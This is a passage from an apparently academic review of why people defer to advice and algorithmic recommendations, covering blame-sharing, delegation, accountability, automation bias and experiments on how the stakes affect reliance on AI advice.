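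Neither reason implies that deference must rise with the stakes, because that depends on how the penalty grows as errors become more costly. The next table starts with the same error costs of 1 and 4 and a penalty of 4, then makes both errors ten times as costly. A lower threshold means more deference to a recommendation to jail. Without a penalty, the threshold would be 20% throughout.

| Penalty for a wrong release against the recommendation | Threshold at the original costs | Threshold at ten times the costs |
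|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4 | 11% | 19% |
| Rises in proportion, to 40 | 11% | 11% |
| Rises faster, to 400 | 11% | 2% |

Loss aversion belongs in the second row because McLaughlin and Spiess show that it produces a penalty proportional to the harm an error causes. It can explain why people follow recommendations too much, but not why they would follow them more when both kinds of error become more harmful. The penalty would have that effect only if it grew faster than the harm, as it might if small mistakes went unnoticed and only disasters led to lawsuits.

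Higher stakes can also make people defer less. McLaughlin and Spiess consider cases where departing from a recommendation imposes a burden on the decision maker even when she turns out to be right. For example, a hospital might require doctors to fill in a form whenever they override an alert. When little is at stake, a doctor may accept an alert that she thinks is wrong to avoid the form. If an error would be serious, she overrides the alert because preventing the error matters more to her than avoiding the form.

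### When an algorithm should recommend at all

If people follow some recommendations too readily, the best recommendation may differ from the decision the algorithm would make by itself. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that when judges are afraid to reject a recommendation to jail, the algorithm should recommend release in some borderline cases where it would otherwise recommend jail. They prove this only for small penalties and under technical conditions, such as that the judge's private information is independent of the algorithm's, given the basic facts of the case.

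An algorithm could also answer "don't know". In the example with two random numbers, this third answer would help even without penalties, because three possible answers convey more information than two. Dividing the algorithm's range into equal thirds would cut the share of wrong decisions from 12.5% to 8.3%. With penalties, a "don't know" also lets the decision maker use her own judgment without going against a recommendation.

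If the neutral answer carries no penalty, a designer can always find a policy that makes the person and the algorithm together at least as accurate as the better of the two alone, with errors weighted by how serious they are. When the person is better, the algorithm can give the neutral answer in every case. When the algorithm is better, it can always recommend the choice it would make itself. The person can follow that recommendation without penalty, so she will depart from it only when she expects to do better even after the penalty.

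Many systems show a risk score instead of a recommendation, but a doctor may still read a high score as an instruction to order a test. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore consider hiding scores in the middle of the range, where they are least informative about what to do. In their model, this can improve decisions on balance, because the doctor no longer fears contradicting a score that barely favoured one action. Hiding a score does remove information, so if people used scores well, it would only make their decisions worse. But the doctor can still infer from a missing score that the risk is neither very high nor very low.

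The case for withholding advice depends on people using it correctly when they face no penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that decision makers may misinterpret recommendations. They also note that if the decision maker and the designer disagree about how serious errors are, pressure to comply may improve decisions by the designer's standard. The usual tendency to underweight advice is a similar problem. If doctors give a good calculator too little weight, some fear of contradicting it could bring them closer to the right weight, and hiding its middling scores would remove information they already underuse.

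## Does acting on advice relieve people of responsibility?

The idea that people defer to share blame assumes that an error is easier to bear when someone else contributed to it, and people do seem to expect this. In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams (2017) asked 196 people to imagine buying an ice cream and not liking it. In one version they had picked the flavour themselves, and in the other they had let the server pick. They rated how responsible they and the server were for the result, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

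| Who picked the flavour | Own responsibility | Jenny's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Jenny | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Participants who let Jenny choose shifted some of the responsibility to her but still gave themselves the larger share. People who take advice but make the final decision themselves would presumably shed even less. Even a small relief from responsibility could affect decisions when an error would do real harm. To test whether it does, researchers have to know what people want relief from.

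### Guilt, criticism and loss

The treasurer of a charity asks an adviser which fund to invest its reserves in. If the fund collapses, she may feel guilty towards the people the charity supports and regret not choosing another fund. These feelings may be milder if she followed advice. The relief depends only on her seeing the decision as partly the adviser's, so she can feel it even if nobody else finds out that she followed advice and the adviser loses nothing.

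She may also worry that the trustees will criticize her. Advice protects her only if they know she took it and accept it as a justification. If they will never learn who chose the fund, she doesn't need the protection.

Following advice can also shift part of a loss to the adviser, but only if he has agreed to bear it. If he has promised to refund part of any loss on the funds he recommends, for example, following his advice is a kind of insurance, which works whether or not anyone is watching.

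| Reason for deferring | If nobody will know who decided | If the adviser bears none of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less guilt or regret | Still applies | Still applies |
| Protection from criticism | Disappears | Still applies, if others accept the advice as an excuse |
| Sharing the loss | Still applies | Disappears |

Harvey and Fischer could have meant any of these three things when they wrote that experienced participants seemed to be sharing responsibility. A simpler explanation than all three is that the adviser may know more.

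### Choosing for other people

Research on delegation, in which people hand a decision over completely, provides the clearest test of what people do when nobody is watching. *Research gives insight into why delegation occurs* (Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham, The Irish Times, 2016) summarises seven experiments in which participants faced choices about meals, hotels, investments or tasks. Participants were two to three times as likely to hand over the choice if it affected someone else and the options were unappealing.

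Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes an experiment in which participants imagined booking a hotel for a business trip, either for themselves or for their boss, and could leave the choice to an office manager. They left it to the manager more often when the room was for the boss, especially when the options were two-star hotels rather than five-star ones.

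The other experiment offered only unappealing hotels. One group of participants booked for themselves, another for a boss who would know that they had made the choice, and a third for a boss who would not know. Participants were more likely to delegate when the boss would know, so the fear of criticism had some effect. But even participants whose boss would never know delegated more than those booking for themselves. The World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016) concludes that the prospect of feeling responsible for another person's bad outcome is enough to make many people delegate.

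Loss sharing cannot explain these results, because the office manager doesn't stay in the bad hotel. A desire for a better choice might explain them, since participants know their own tastes better than their boss's, and an office manager may have booked for the boss before.

The researchers have two replies. Participants delegated only to people who could take responsibility for the decision, whether or not those people had any expertise. They also did not avoid the choice in other ways, such as postponing it or tossing a coin. The result about expertise is more important. The coin result shows that participants weren't just trying to save themselves the trouble of choosing, but someone who wanted a better hotel wouldn't toss a coin either.

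These findings may not carry over to advice. Participants avoided delegating when they would still bear official responsibility for the outcome. They also avoided delegating to people below them in rank, because they expected to be blamed anyway. A person who takes advice usually keeps official responsibility, since she signs the referral or the purchase order and answers for it. If people care mainly about official responsibility, advice offers them much less relief than delegation does. Advice may still ease guilt, but these experiments did not test that.

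### Regret and difficult choices

The later experiments in *Delegating Decisions* concern choices people make for themselves. Steffel and Williams argue that people delegate difficult choices because they expect to regret a wrong one. In one experiment, 366 students could choose a pair of earphones to keep or let the experimenter choose for them. When the options were two similar pairs of earbuds, 28% let the experimenter choose, compared with 11% when the options were earbuds and a clearly different pair of headphones.

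People may delegate a difficult choice between two similar products simply because a mistake would matter little and the choice isn't worth the effort. To check this, Steffel and Williams varied importance and difficulty separately. They asked 815 people to imagine joining a health plan and either choosing between two new doctors or letting their current doctor choose for them. In the easy version, one doctor had better office hours and shorter waiting times. In the difficult version, each doctor was better on only one of the two. For some participants the choice was binding for a year and expensive to reverse, and for others it was free to change at any time.

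| | Easy choice | Difficult choice |
|---|---|---|
| Less important | 28% delegated | 48% delegated |
| More important | 29% delegated | 41% delegated |

Difficulty raised delegation from 29% to 44% overall, while importance had no detectable effect. This is one of the few experiments to separate the two, but it is a weak test of high stakes because participants who faced the binding choice rated its importance at only 4.9 out of 7, against 4.6 for the others, and any bad outcome would have fallen on themselves. The result is consistent with the earlier calculation that sharing blame does not, by itself, give people a reason to defer more as errors become more serious.

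If people mainly want to avoid responsibility, they should be willing to hand a difficult choice to someone who knows no more than they do. Steffel and Williams tested this with 403 people who imagined renting one of two foreign films, with a friend offering to help them pick. Participants could ask the friend which film to rent and then rent it, which amounts to adopting advice outright. Some were told the friend had seen both films, and others that the friend had seen neither.

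Participants were more willing to rely on a friend who had seen the films than on one who hadn't (68% against 42%). But making the choice harder raised reliance by a similar amount for both, from 57% to 79% with the informed friend and from 30% to 54% with the uninformed one. Steffel and Williams take this as evidence that people want to shed responsibility. The evidence isn't decisive, because a friend who hasn't seen a film may still know what a person likes. In a separate test, people rated the uninformed friend's relevant expertise at 3.8 out of 7, well above "not at all".

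Another experiment tried to separate regret from disappointment. People feel disappointed when something turns out badly for any reason, but they feel regret when they think their own choice caused it. Delegating can remove the regret but not the risk of disappointment. Steffel and Williams had 823 people rank 14 ice cream flavours and then offered them two. The two flavours were either close together or far apart in the person's ranking, and either both fairly appealing or both unappealing. Participants rated how much they wanted the server to choose, from 1 to 7.

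Their average rating was 3.8 when the flavours were close in appeal and 3.4 when they were far apart. Ratings did not differ reliably between two appealing flavours and two unappealing ones, although disappointment is more likely with two unappealing ones. In a similar experiment, 590 people could also choose to have no ice cream. When both flavours were unappealing, more people walked away (9% against 1%), but the share who delegated hardly changed. People who wanted to avoid a bad flavour left, as letting the server choose did not help them avoid one.

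Participants in the larger experiment also rated how much regret and disappointment they would expect if they chose alone. Steffel and Williams's analysis linked difficulty to expected regret, and expected regret to delegation, but found no direct link between disappointment and delegation. The link through regret was small, and neither emotion explained most of the measured effect of difficulty on delegation. Participants also rated their expected regret after saying whether they would delegate, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given.

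So the evidence for an inward motive is stronger for choices that affect other people, where it holds even when the choices are anonymous, than for choices people make for themselves. Regret may play a part in the latter, but how hard the choice feels explains more.

### What cancer patients and their families say

Most of these experiments concern trivial or imaginary losses. In *Advance care planning for patients with cancer and family caregivers in Indonesia*, Martina, Kustanti and colleagues (2022) interviewed people whose decisions were real and serious. They spoke with 16 cancer patients and 15 family caregivers from other families at two hospitals in Jakarta and Yogyakarta. The interviews lasted about 45 minutes each and covered how participants had received medical information, how they made decisions and whether they wanted to plan future care.

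Some patients wanted to share decisions to avoid regret or blame if treatment went badly. A 62-year-old woman with breast cancer said she always involved the whole family, since otherwise "I will be the one who is blamed". Caregivers had the same worry. The 35-year-old daughter of a leukaemia patient wanted everyone in the family to have a say, with something like a majority vote, because she was afraid of being blamed later.

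Both women describe protection against criticism that they fear from their own relatives. Relatives who were involved in the decision can hardly complain about it afterwards. An outside expert could not give the same protection, because for this purpose an adviser's knowledge matters less than whether he is one of the people who might later object.

The wish to avoid regret did not always lead people to defer. A 67-year-old woman with lung cancer also discussed her options with her family but insisted on making the final decision herself so that she would have no regrets. She apparently expected to regret following someone else's wishes more than making her own mistake. Other participants gave reasons for deferring that were unrelated to blame. A man with lymphoma trusted his doctor because doctors have more experience, and a woman with the same disease left decisions to her children because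 she could not follow the medical explanations.

Martina and colleagues did not set out to compare the reasons people gave, and they do not report how many people gave each one. They also warn that the participants were relatively well-educated volunteers, and that the interviewers' healthcare background may have affected the answers. The interviews show that some people knowingly share serious decisions to avoid blame, but not how common this is or whether these families would decide differently if nobody could blame them.

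### What happens when people must justify their decisions

If people follow advice to protect themselves from criticism, they should follow it more when they expect to have to justify their decisions. Automation researchers have tested the opposite idea, that accountability might stop people from following machines uncritically.

Automation bias occurs when people rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task. They tracked a target, watched a map and pressed buttons when gauges entered a danger zone. Half had a computerised aid that alerted them to events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

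On six occasions the aid's recommendation contradicted the other instruments. Participants followed it an average of 3.9 times, and 23% followed it all six times. On six other occasions the aid failed to alert them to an event. They missed an average of 2.4 of these events, while students without an aid missed 0.2 of them.

These students underestimated the aid. They thought its recommendations were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They got 89 out of 100 events right, compared with 84 for students without the aid, but they would have done better still if they had glanced at the gauges before following it. Many people may therefore follow bad advice simply because they have stopped checking, without thinking about blame.

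Accountability should reduce their errors, because a person who expects to explain a decision has a reason to check the gauges. Several findings suggest that it does. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested social accountability as a remedy with two groups of participants. Wilkins, in a university thesis on people and automation, lists a 2000 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick among the studies in which accountability improved performance. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite cockpit research in which social accountability reduced automation bias.

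*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a related experiment in which 52 students told friends from enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers had made accountable. Accountable students seem to have guarded better against bad advice. The size of this benefit is uncertain because 52 students is a small sample for comparing four combinations of accountability and reliability.

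Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which they could follow a faulty aid or miss a problem it had not detected. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because pilots are already used to answering for other people's lives. The researchers found a link only when they later compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. If pilots who feel accountable do make fewer errors, the reason may be that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check their instruments more often.

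Fear of criticism made people less likely to follow bad advice in some studies and made no clear difference in the study of pilots. These results count against the simple theory that people follow advice to avoid blame, which predicts that fear of criticism should make them rely on advice more. The results do not rule out that people sometimes use advice as an excuse. Advice was a poor excuse in these tasks because the correct information was on the screen, so a student who made an error by following the aid could not easily claim that anyone would have done the same.

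### When accountability makes people follow advice

Accountability makes an error worse for the decision maker. If an adviser is less likely to be right than she is, this gives her a reason to follow him only if doing so would reduce her blame, as in the earlier example of shared blame. Whether accountability makes her more careful or merely more compliant therefore depends on how the people she answers to view the advice.

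Knowing the expected answer has this effect. Suppose a general practitioner has to explain her referrals to a senior partner. If she doesn't know what he thinks of the risk calculator, she has to be ready to explain why she ignored it or why she relied on it. The best preparation is to work out whether its estimate makes sense for this patient. If she knows that he expects doctors to follow the calculator, she can satisfy him by following it, even when the patient has told her something it doesn't take into account. McLaughlin and Spiess's example of a doctor who must show in court that she followed accepted practice is a more serious case of this.

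Writing about managers in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that people who are more accountable often work harder and decide better, but that people who try to anticipate a third party's preferences can decide worse. This pressure can also discourage people from using advice. A doctor accountable to a senior partner who distrusts calculators would underuse a good one.

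Whether people follow advice to avoid blame also depends on whether their audience will judge how they decided or only the outcome. The charity's treasurer could choose a sound fund and still lose money. If the trustees will ask what she checked and why she disagreed with her adviser, she can reject bad advice and defend her decision even if she is unlucky. If they will look only at the loss, good reasons won't protect her, and she may prefer to follow the adviser so that she can at least blame him. That helps only if the trustees accept the excuse. If they hold her responsible for every loss, she has no reason to follow him just to avoid blame.

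The cockpit findings may not extend to decisions that depend on predictions. Research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in an aircraft, where a person could in principle discover the right answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish these from prediction tasks, such as judging whether a defendant will return to court, which even a perfect reader of the evidence will sometimes get wrong. Checking protects an accountable person less in a prediction task than in a diagnostic one, so having followed advice becomes a more useful defence. Experiments in which accountability reduced automation bias may therefore be a poor guide to how judges, investors and others who have to forecast will behave.

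Decision aids may also change how responsible people feel. Cummings, writing about military systems in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that an aid could weaken its user's sense of moral agency, and with it accountability. If so, telling people they are accountable may not be enough, because they also have to feel that the decision is theirs. That would fit the study of pilots, in which the instruction itself had no clear effect.

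### Do people who pass the buck rely more on ChatGPT?

Some people habitually avoid decisions. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann described this as a way of coping with stress, and a questionnaire based on their work measures it as "buckpassing". If people use AI advice to escape responsibility, those who score high on buckpassing should be the most likely to do so.

In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 810 volunteers from 69 countries. Participants imagined that their manager had asked them to prepare a nutrition pamphlet for a children's health organisation. They had to decide whether each of ten statements was a fact or a myth, such as the myth that pregnant women should eat for two. For each statement, they could answer immediately or first see ChatGPT's answer, and then ask for its explanation if they wanted. The researchers had prepared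 these answers in advance so that four of the ten were wrong, and they warned participants that the AI could make mistakes.

People with low buckpassing scores looked at ChatGPT's answer 25% of the time, and people with high scores 33% of the time. The link was statistically significant when Mei and colleagues included only the three decision-making styles they had measured, but weakened slightly, to p = 0.06, when they also controlled for age, education, nutrition knowledge and opinion of AI. Each extra point on the 12-point buckpassing scale was also associated with 9% higher odds of reporting greater reliance on the AI. People spent an average of 14 seconds on the explanations they opened, and about 0.4 seconds less for each extra buckpassing point.

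None of these measures directly shows that habitual buck-passers followed wrong advice more often. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 71% for people with low buck-passing scores, and Mei and colleagues found no significant difference between the decision-making styles. Looking at the AI's answer was much more strongly linked to accuracy, which was higher in some cases and lower in others.

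| | Correct answers after looking at ChatGPT's answer | Correct answers without looking |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT was right | 90% | 84% |
| ChatGPT was wrong | 23% | 57% |

With ChatGPT wrong on four answers in ten, these rates imply an accuracy of about 63% for someone who always looked and 73% for someone who never did. But before the researchers added more errors, ChatGPT had been wrong on only 3 of the 30 statements they drew from. At that error rate, the same rates would give 83% with ChatGPT and 81% without. These estimates are rough, since people probably looked when they were unsure and might have done badly on those statements anyway. Still, they show that whether it is a mistake to consult an AI more often depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether the person notices.

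The study also cannot establish that buck-passers were trying to escape responsibility. The pamphlet was imaginary, so mistakes in it could not harm a child or lead a manager to complain. Everyone had the same scenario, so the study could not compare high stakes with low stakes, or people who would have to answer for their mistakes with people who would not. Mei and colleagues did not ask whether using ChatGPT made participants feel less responsible.

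The questionnaire makes the motive even harder to identify. One of its buckpassing statements is "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me", and a person might agree with that out of respect for expertise. Mei and colleagues suggest that people with high scores may have turned to ChatGPT because they had less confidence in their own decisions, a reason that doesn't have to involve blame.

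## Do people rely more on AI advice when errors cost them?

The study of habitual buck-passers could not show whether people follow ChatGPT more closely when mistakes have worse consequences for them. To test that, researchers have to vary the stakes while keeping the questions and the AI system the same. Several experiments do this, or come close to it, but their results disagree. In one, higher stakes seem to have made people follow wrong advice more often. In two other projects, people who earned money for accuracy followed wrong advice less often. In a fourth, the result depends on how one analyses the data.

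### An invented disease

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) showed participants pictures, presented as X-rays, of imaginary creatures built from eight blocks. Participants decided whether each creature was healthy or had "osteocuboid degeneration", an invented disease. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two symptoms from a list. Because nobody is an expert on an invented disease, Johnson could study something like medical diagnosis without recruiting doctors.

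Participants first practised on 20 pictures, with suggestions from an AI system and the correct answers. They then diagnosed 40 new pictures alone, and afterwards the same 40 in a different order with AI advice. The AI was right on 28 of the 40 (70%), the same rate as in the practice round, so participants had some chance to learn how often it went wrong.

Johnson raised the stakes in two ways at once. The low-stakes group expected a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink if they got fewer than 75% of the diagnoses right, and read that the disease was mild. The other group expected £4.50, which would shrink below 90% accuracy and disappear at 75%. They read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and a warning on the screen reminded them. (In the end, everyone received £4.50.)

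Johnson predicted that people with more to lose would be more accurate and would follow wrong advice less. Instead, they took longer over each diagnosis, gave more wrong answers when the AI was wrong, and were no more accurate overall. Their trust in the AI, which he measured with a questionnaire, was about the same as in the low-stakes group.

The wrong answers after wrong advice include mistakes that the participant had already made alone. Johnson also looked separately at cases where the participant had been right alone and the AI was wrong. The typical participant kept the right answer in 42% of these cases when the stakes were low and in 33% when they were higher, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). When the AI was right and the participant had been wrong, the typical participant switched to the right answer in 61% of cases with low stakes and 67% with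 higher stakes, a difference that could easily be chance. If both differences are real, people with more at stake deferred slightly more to both good and bad advice, which would explain why their accuracy did not change.

The result is tentative. Only 52 people took part, 24 in one group and 28 in the other. A study this small can reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The difference in decision time was 0.44 standard deviations. Johnson reports it as significant, but a difference of that size would not normally be significant in such small groups.

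It is also unclear whether the two groups felt that different amounts were at stake. Both rated the importance of the diagnoses at a median of 5 on a five-point scale. Because the low-stakes group's median was already at the top of the scale, the high-stakes group's median could not have been higher, even if that group felt more pressure.

In Johnson's study, people who deliberated longer were better at resisting wrong advice when little was at stake, but not when more was at stake. In the low-stakes group, each standard deviation of extra time was associated with about three times the odds of keeping a right answer (an odds ratio of 3.09). For the higher-stakes group, the model multiplies that ratio by 0.32, which gives 0.99, and an odds ratio of 1 means no relationship. Johnson concludes that people who deliberated longer deferred more to wrong advice when more was at stake, which is a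 stronger claim than his model supports.

The extra deference is hard to explain as an attempt to protect the bonus. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right 70% of the time and, if the bonus shrank evenly between the two limits, would have kept £1.00 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the high-stakes group. Johnson suggests that people could not verify their own judgments because the creatures were so complex, and that under pressure they fell back on the AI, perhaps out of inertia or because they felt less responsible. He measured neither inertia nor feelings of responsibility, so both explanations are guesses.

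### Losing a bonus over fake hotel reviews

Haduong and Smith (2024) concluded that people use AI advice more appropriately when more is at stake. Their paper, *Raising the Stakes*, shares its main title with Johnson's. In a task similar to the one used by Schemmer and colleagues, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, both before and after seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and did not tell participants how accurate it was.

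One group expected fixed pay for the 16 reviews. In the other group, each mistake cost 80 cents of a possible $2 bonus on eight reviews and 10 cents of a possible $1 bonus on the other eight. The first experiment had 40 people in the fixed-pay group and 45 in the penalty group.

When a mistake cost 80 cents, people corrected more of their wrong answers after correct advice than the fixed-pay group did (p = 0.008), and they were no worse at keeping correct answers when the advice was wrong. When a mistake cost only 10 cents, people gave up correct answers more often than the fixed-pay group did (p = 0.013). Haduong and Smith took this to mean that high stakes made people more careful, while low stakes left them inclined to go along with the AI.

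But the better reliance did not produce better answers. Final accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% when people could lose money, about what they would get by tossing a coin. The evidence that reliance improved is also weak. Haduong and Smith report an effect size of 0.023 for the improvement at 80 cents, on a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means no overlap between them. A difference that small should not be statistically significant with 85 people. The test may have treated each answer as if it came from a different person, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

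They also compare both levels of stakes with fixed pay, but do not report a direct test of 80 cents against 10 cents, which they need to support their main conclusion.

Haduong and Smith's regression analyses, which use one figure per person, give a different impression. In the first experiment, the rate of correct switches was 0.03 higher among people who could lose money (standard error 0.02), which is too uncertain to count as an effect. In a second experiment, another 76 people also saw highlighted words that were supposed to explain the AI's prediction. When the two experiments were combined, for a total of 161 people, one result was statistically significant. People on fixed pay had a 0.03 higher rate of keeping right answers against wrong advice (standard error 0.01). This suggests that people who could lose money were slightly more prone to overreliance, but the result combines the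 80-cent and 10-cent reviews, so it doesn't show the effect of the higher stakes.

The payment rule may have weakened the experiment. Three mistakes on the 80-cent reviews lost a participant the whole $2, and any further mistakes cost nothing. Someone guessing at random had about a one-in-seven chance of keeping any of it. Participants got no feedback, so they did not know when the money was gone, but those who found the task hopeless had little reason to try harder. Haduong and Smith also rejected about 75% of submissions because people failed attention checks, seemed distracted or used AI to answer the written questions, so the remaining participants may differ from typical users of AI advice.

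### When the AI is almost always wrong

The largest experiments on this question gave people advice that was almost always wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film. They chose details that people rarely describe online because a language model was likely to invent answers about them. Participants could always say they did not know.

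The project had five experiments with 3,132 people in total. The first two compared people with and without access to AI, with no money at stake. Participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in the other, compared with 6% and 3% for those with AI.

The other three experiments also varied the stakes. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. Over six questions, they could earn or lose at most 60 cents, which is very little, but the basic payment for taking part was only £0.30.

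In the third experiment (Study 2 in the paper's numbering), people with money at stake asked for AI advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for people with nothing at stake. In Study 3, the researchers repeated the payment rule alongside every question so that participants would remember it, and the averages were 4.53 with money at stake and 5.27 without. The table shows how the 843 participants in Study 3 answered. The figures for wrong answers are the total minus the other two.

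| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, nothing at stake | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI available, nothing at stake | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 76% | 8% |

Putting money at stake only slightly reduced the harm from wrong AI advice. With nothing at stake, access to AI lowered the share of right answers from 28% to 11%, so people must have replaced some of their own right answers with wrong ones from the AI. With money at stake, people with AI got 16% right. Under the payment rule, they would have lost about 36 cents each on average, while people without AI would have lost about 3 cents and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

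Access to AI also made people much more confident, even though the AI's answers were invented. In Study 2, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With nothing at stake, the average was 30 for people relying on memory and 76 for people with AI. When mistakes cost them money, the averages were 38 and 74. This confidence may help explain why people with AI so seldom declined to answer.

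The researchers predicted that money would encourage people to admit ignorance, but less so when AI was available. The second part of that prediction failed. In Study 3, money raised the share of declined answers by a similar amount in both groups, nine percentage points without AI and six with it. In Study 2, where participants read the payment rule only once, money had no clear effect on declining in either group, possibly because small stakes change behaviour only when people are often reminded of them.

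The drop in requests is the opposite of what happened on the Norwegian game show, where contestants saved their three requests for the most valuable rounds. In the film experiments, people could ask as often as they liked, and with nothing at stake they asked on nearly every question, so requests could hardly increase when errors were costly. Those who asked less often when errors were costly may have decided it was worth searching their own memory first.

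The main limitation is that the advice was almost always wrong. Any reduction in reliance was bound to improve accuracy, whether people had noticed the errors or had become warier of AI in general. If the AI had been right on nine questions out of ten, the same wariness would have lowered their accuracy. Suppose people can answer 28% of the questions correctly on their own and follow the AI's advice whenever they request it. Each request they skip then lowers their chance of answering that question correctly by 62 percentage points. Making 0.74 fewer requests, the drop in Study 3, would lower their average score by nearly half a question out of six. The experiments therefore show that money can reduce overreliance, but not that it makes people better at telling good advice from bad.

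Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. If having money at stake had led many of them to use a search engine, the group without AI should have become more accurate too. That group's accuracy rose from 28% to 33% when money was at stake in Study 2, but it did not rise in Study 3.

### Rewards combined with feedback

An experiment can show whether people become more selective only if it includes both good and bad advice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included both in three experiments with 1,372 people. The experiments used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an intuitive answer that is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

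Participants could consult an AI chatbot on most questions and then answer as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, compared with answering without AI, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI system's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

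In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told immediately after each question whether they had been right. The other 212 got neither rewards nor feedback. Everyone answered one randomly placed question without the chatbot, to measure how well they did alone.

| | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
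|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when they consulted it and it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected its answer when they consulted it and it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Answered correctly without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Answered correctly when the available chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Answered correctly when the available chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The first two rows are the best evidence in these experiments that people can become more selective about which advice they follow. Without rewards and feedback, participants who consulted the chatbot followed it almost as often when it was wrong (80%) as when it was right (88%). With rewards and feedback, participants rejected wrong answers twice as often and accepted slightly more right ones. A general distrust of AI would have made them reject more right answers too. But when they consulted the chatbot and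 it was wrong, they still followed it most of the time.

We can't tell how much of this improvement came from the money, because Shaw and Nave did not have separate groups that received only rewards or only feedback. Feedback alone teaches people that a chatbot makes mistakes, even when those mistakes cost them nothing, just as it helped people tell good advisers from poor ones in Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiment.

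Much of the gain also had little to do with how people treated advice. On the question they answered alone, people with rewards and feedback did 22 points better, more than the 15 points they gained when the chatbot was wrong. With rewards and feedback, accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose even among people who used it once or never, from 42% to 60%, compared with a rise from 27% to 41% among those who used it more often. Rewards and feedback seem to have made people solve the problems more carefully, which helped those who had consulted the chatbot notice its mistakes.

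A faulty chatbot lowered people's accuracy at least as much when they had rewards and feedback as when they didn't. Participants with rewards and feedback were 19 points less accurate with the chatbot than without it, compared with 12 points for the other participants. The comparison is rough because it relies on one unaided question per person. But it suggests that people who had become better at the task still gave up many right answers they could have found themselves.

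High-stakes decisions are often urgent, and Shaw and Nave's second experiment tested the effect of time pressure by giving some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per question. The limit lowered unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%, but people who consulted the chatbot accepted its wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). They hadn't been checking its answers much even without the limit.

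### How the results compare

The table leaves out the film experiments that put no money at stake and the experiments of Shaw and Nave that did not reward accuracy.

| Task | People | How often the AI was right | What depended on the answer | Result with higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing invented creatures | 52 | 70% | A bonus of £4.50 instead of £1.50, and a more serious imaginary disease | Probably more overreliance, no change in accuracy |
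| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 161 | 50% | 80 or 10 cents per mistake, until the bonus ran out | Mixed changes in reliance, no change in accuracy |
| Recalling film details | 2,508 | Almost never | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | Less overreliance, higher accuracy with AI |
| Solving reasoning problems | 450 | Varied by question | 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer, plus feedback | Less overreliance, slightly less underreliance, higher accuracy |

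None of these experiments found anything close to the doubling that Harvey and Fischer reported. Even if we accept Johnson's result, people with more at stake deferred to wrong advice in about 67% of cases, compared with 58% for people with less at stake.

The quality of the adviser may matter more than the stakes. In *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis from Milan-Bicocca, Introzzi (2025) found that more competent advisers improved people's use of advice more than changes in economic stakes did. This fits the earlier calculation of the best weight on advice. Higher stakes tended to slow people's responses without noticeably improving the accuracy of their final judgments. Johnson similarly found that extra time did not increase accuracy.

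### What could explain the disagreement

The AI's accuracy differed greatly between experiments, which explains why a given change in reliance helped in one and might hurt in another, but not why reliance changed in different directions. If higher stakes simply made people rely less on AI, people would do better in the film experiments, where the advice was nearly always wrong, and worse where it was usually right. But no single shift in reliance fits the results. With rewards and feedback, people rejected more of the chatbot's wrong advice and accepted more of its right advice. In Johnson's experiment, where the AI was right 70% of the time, people apparently deferred more.

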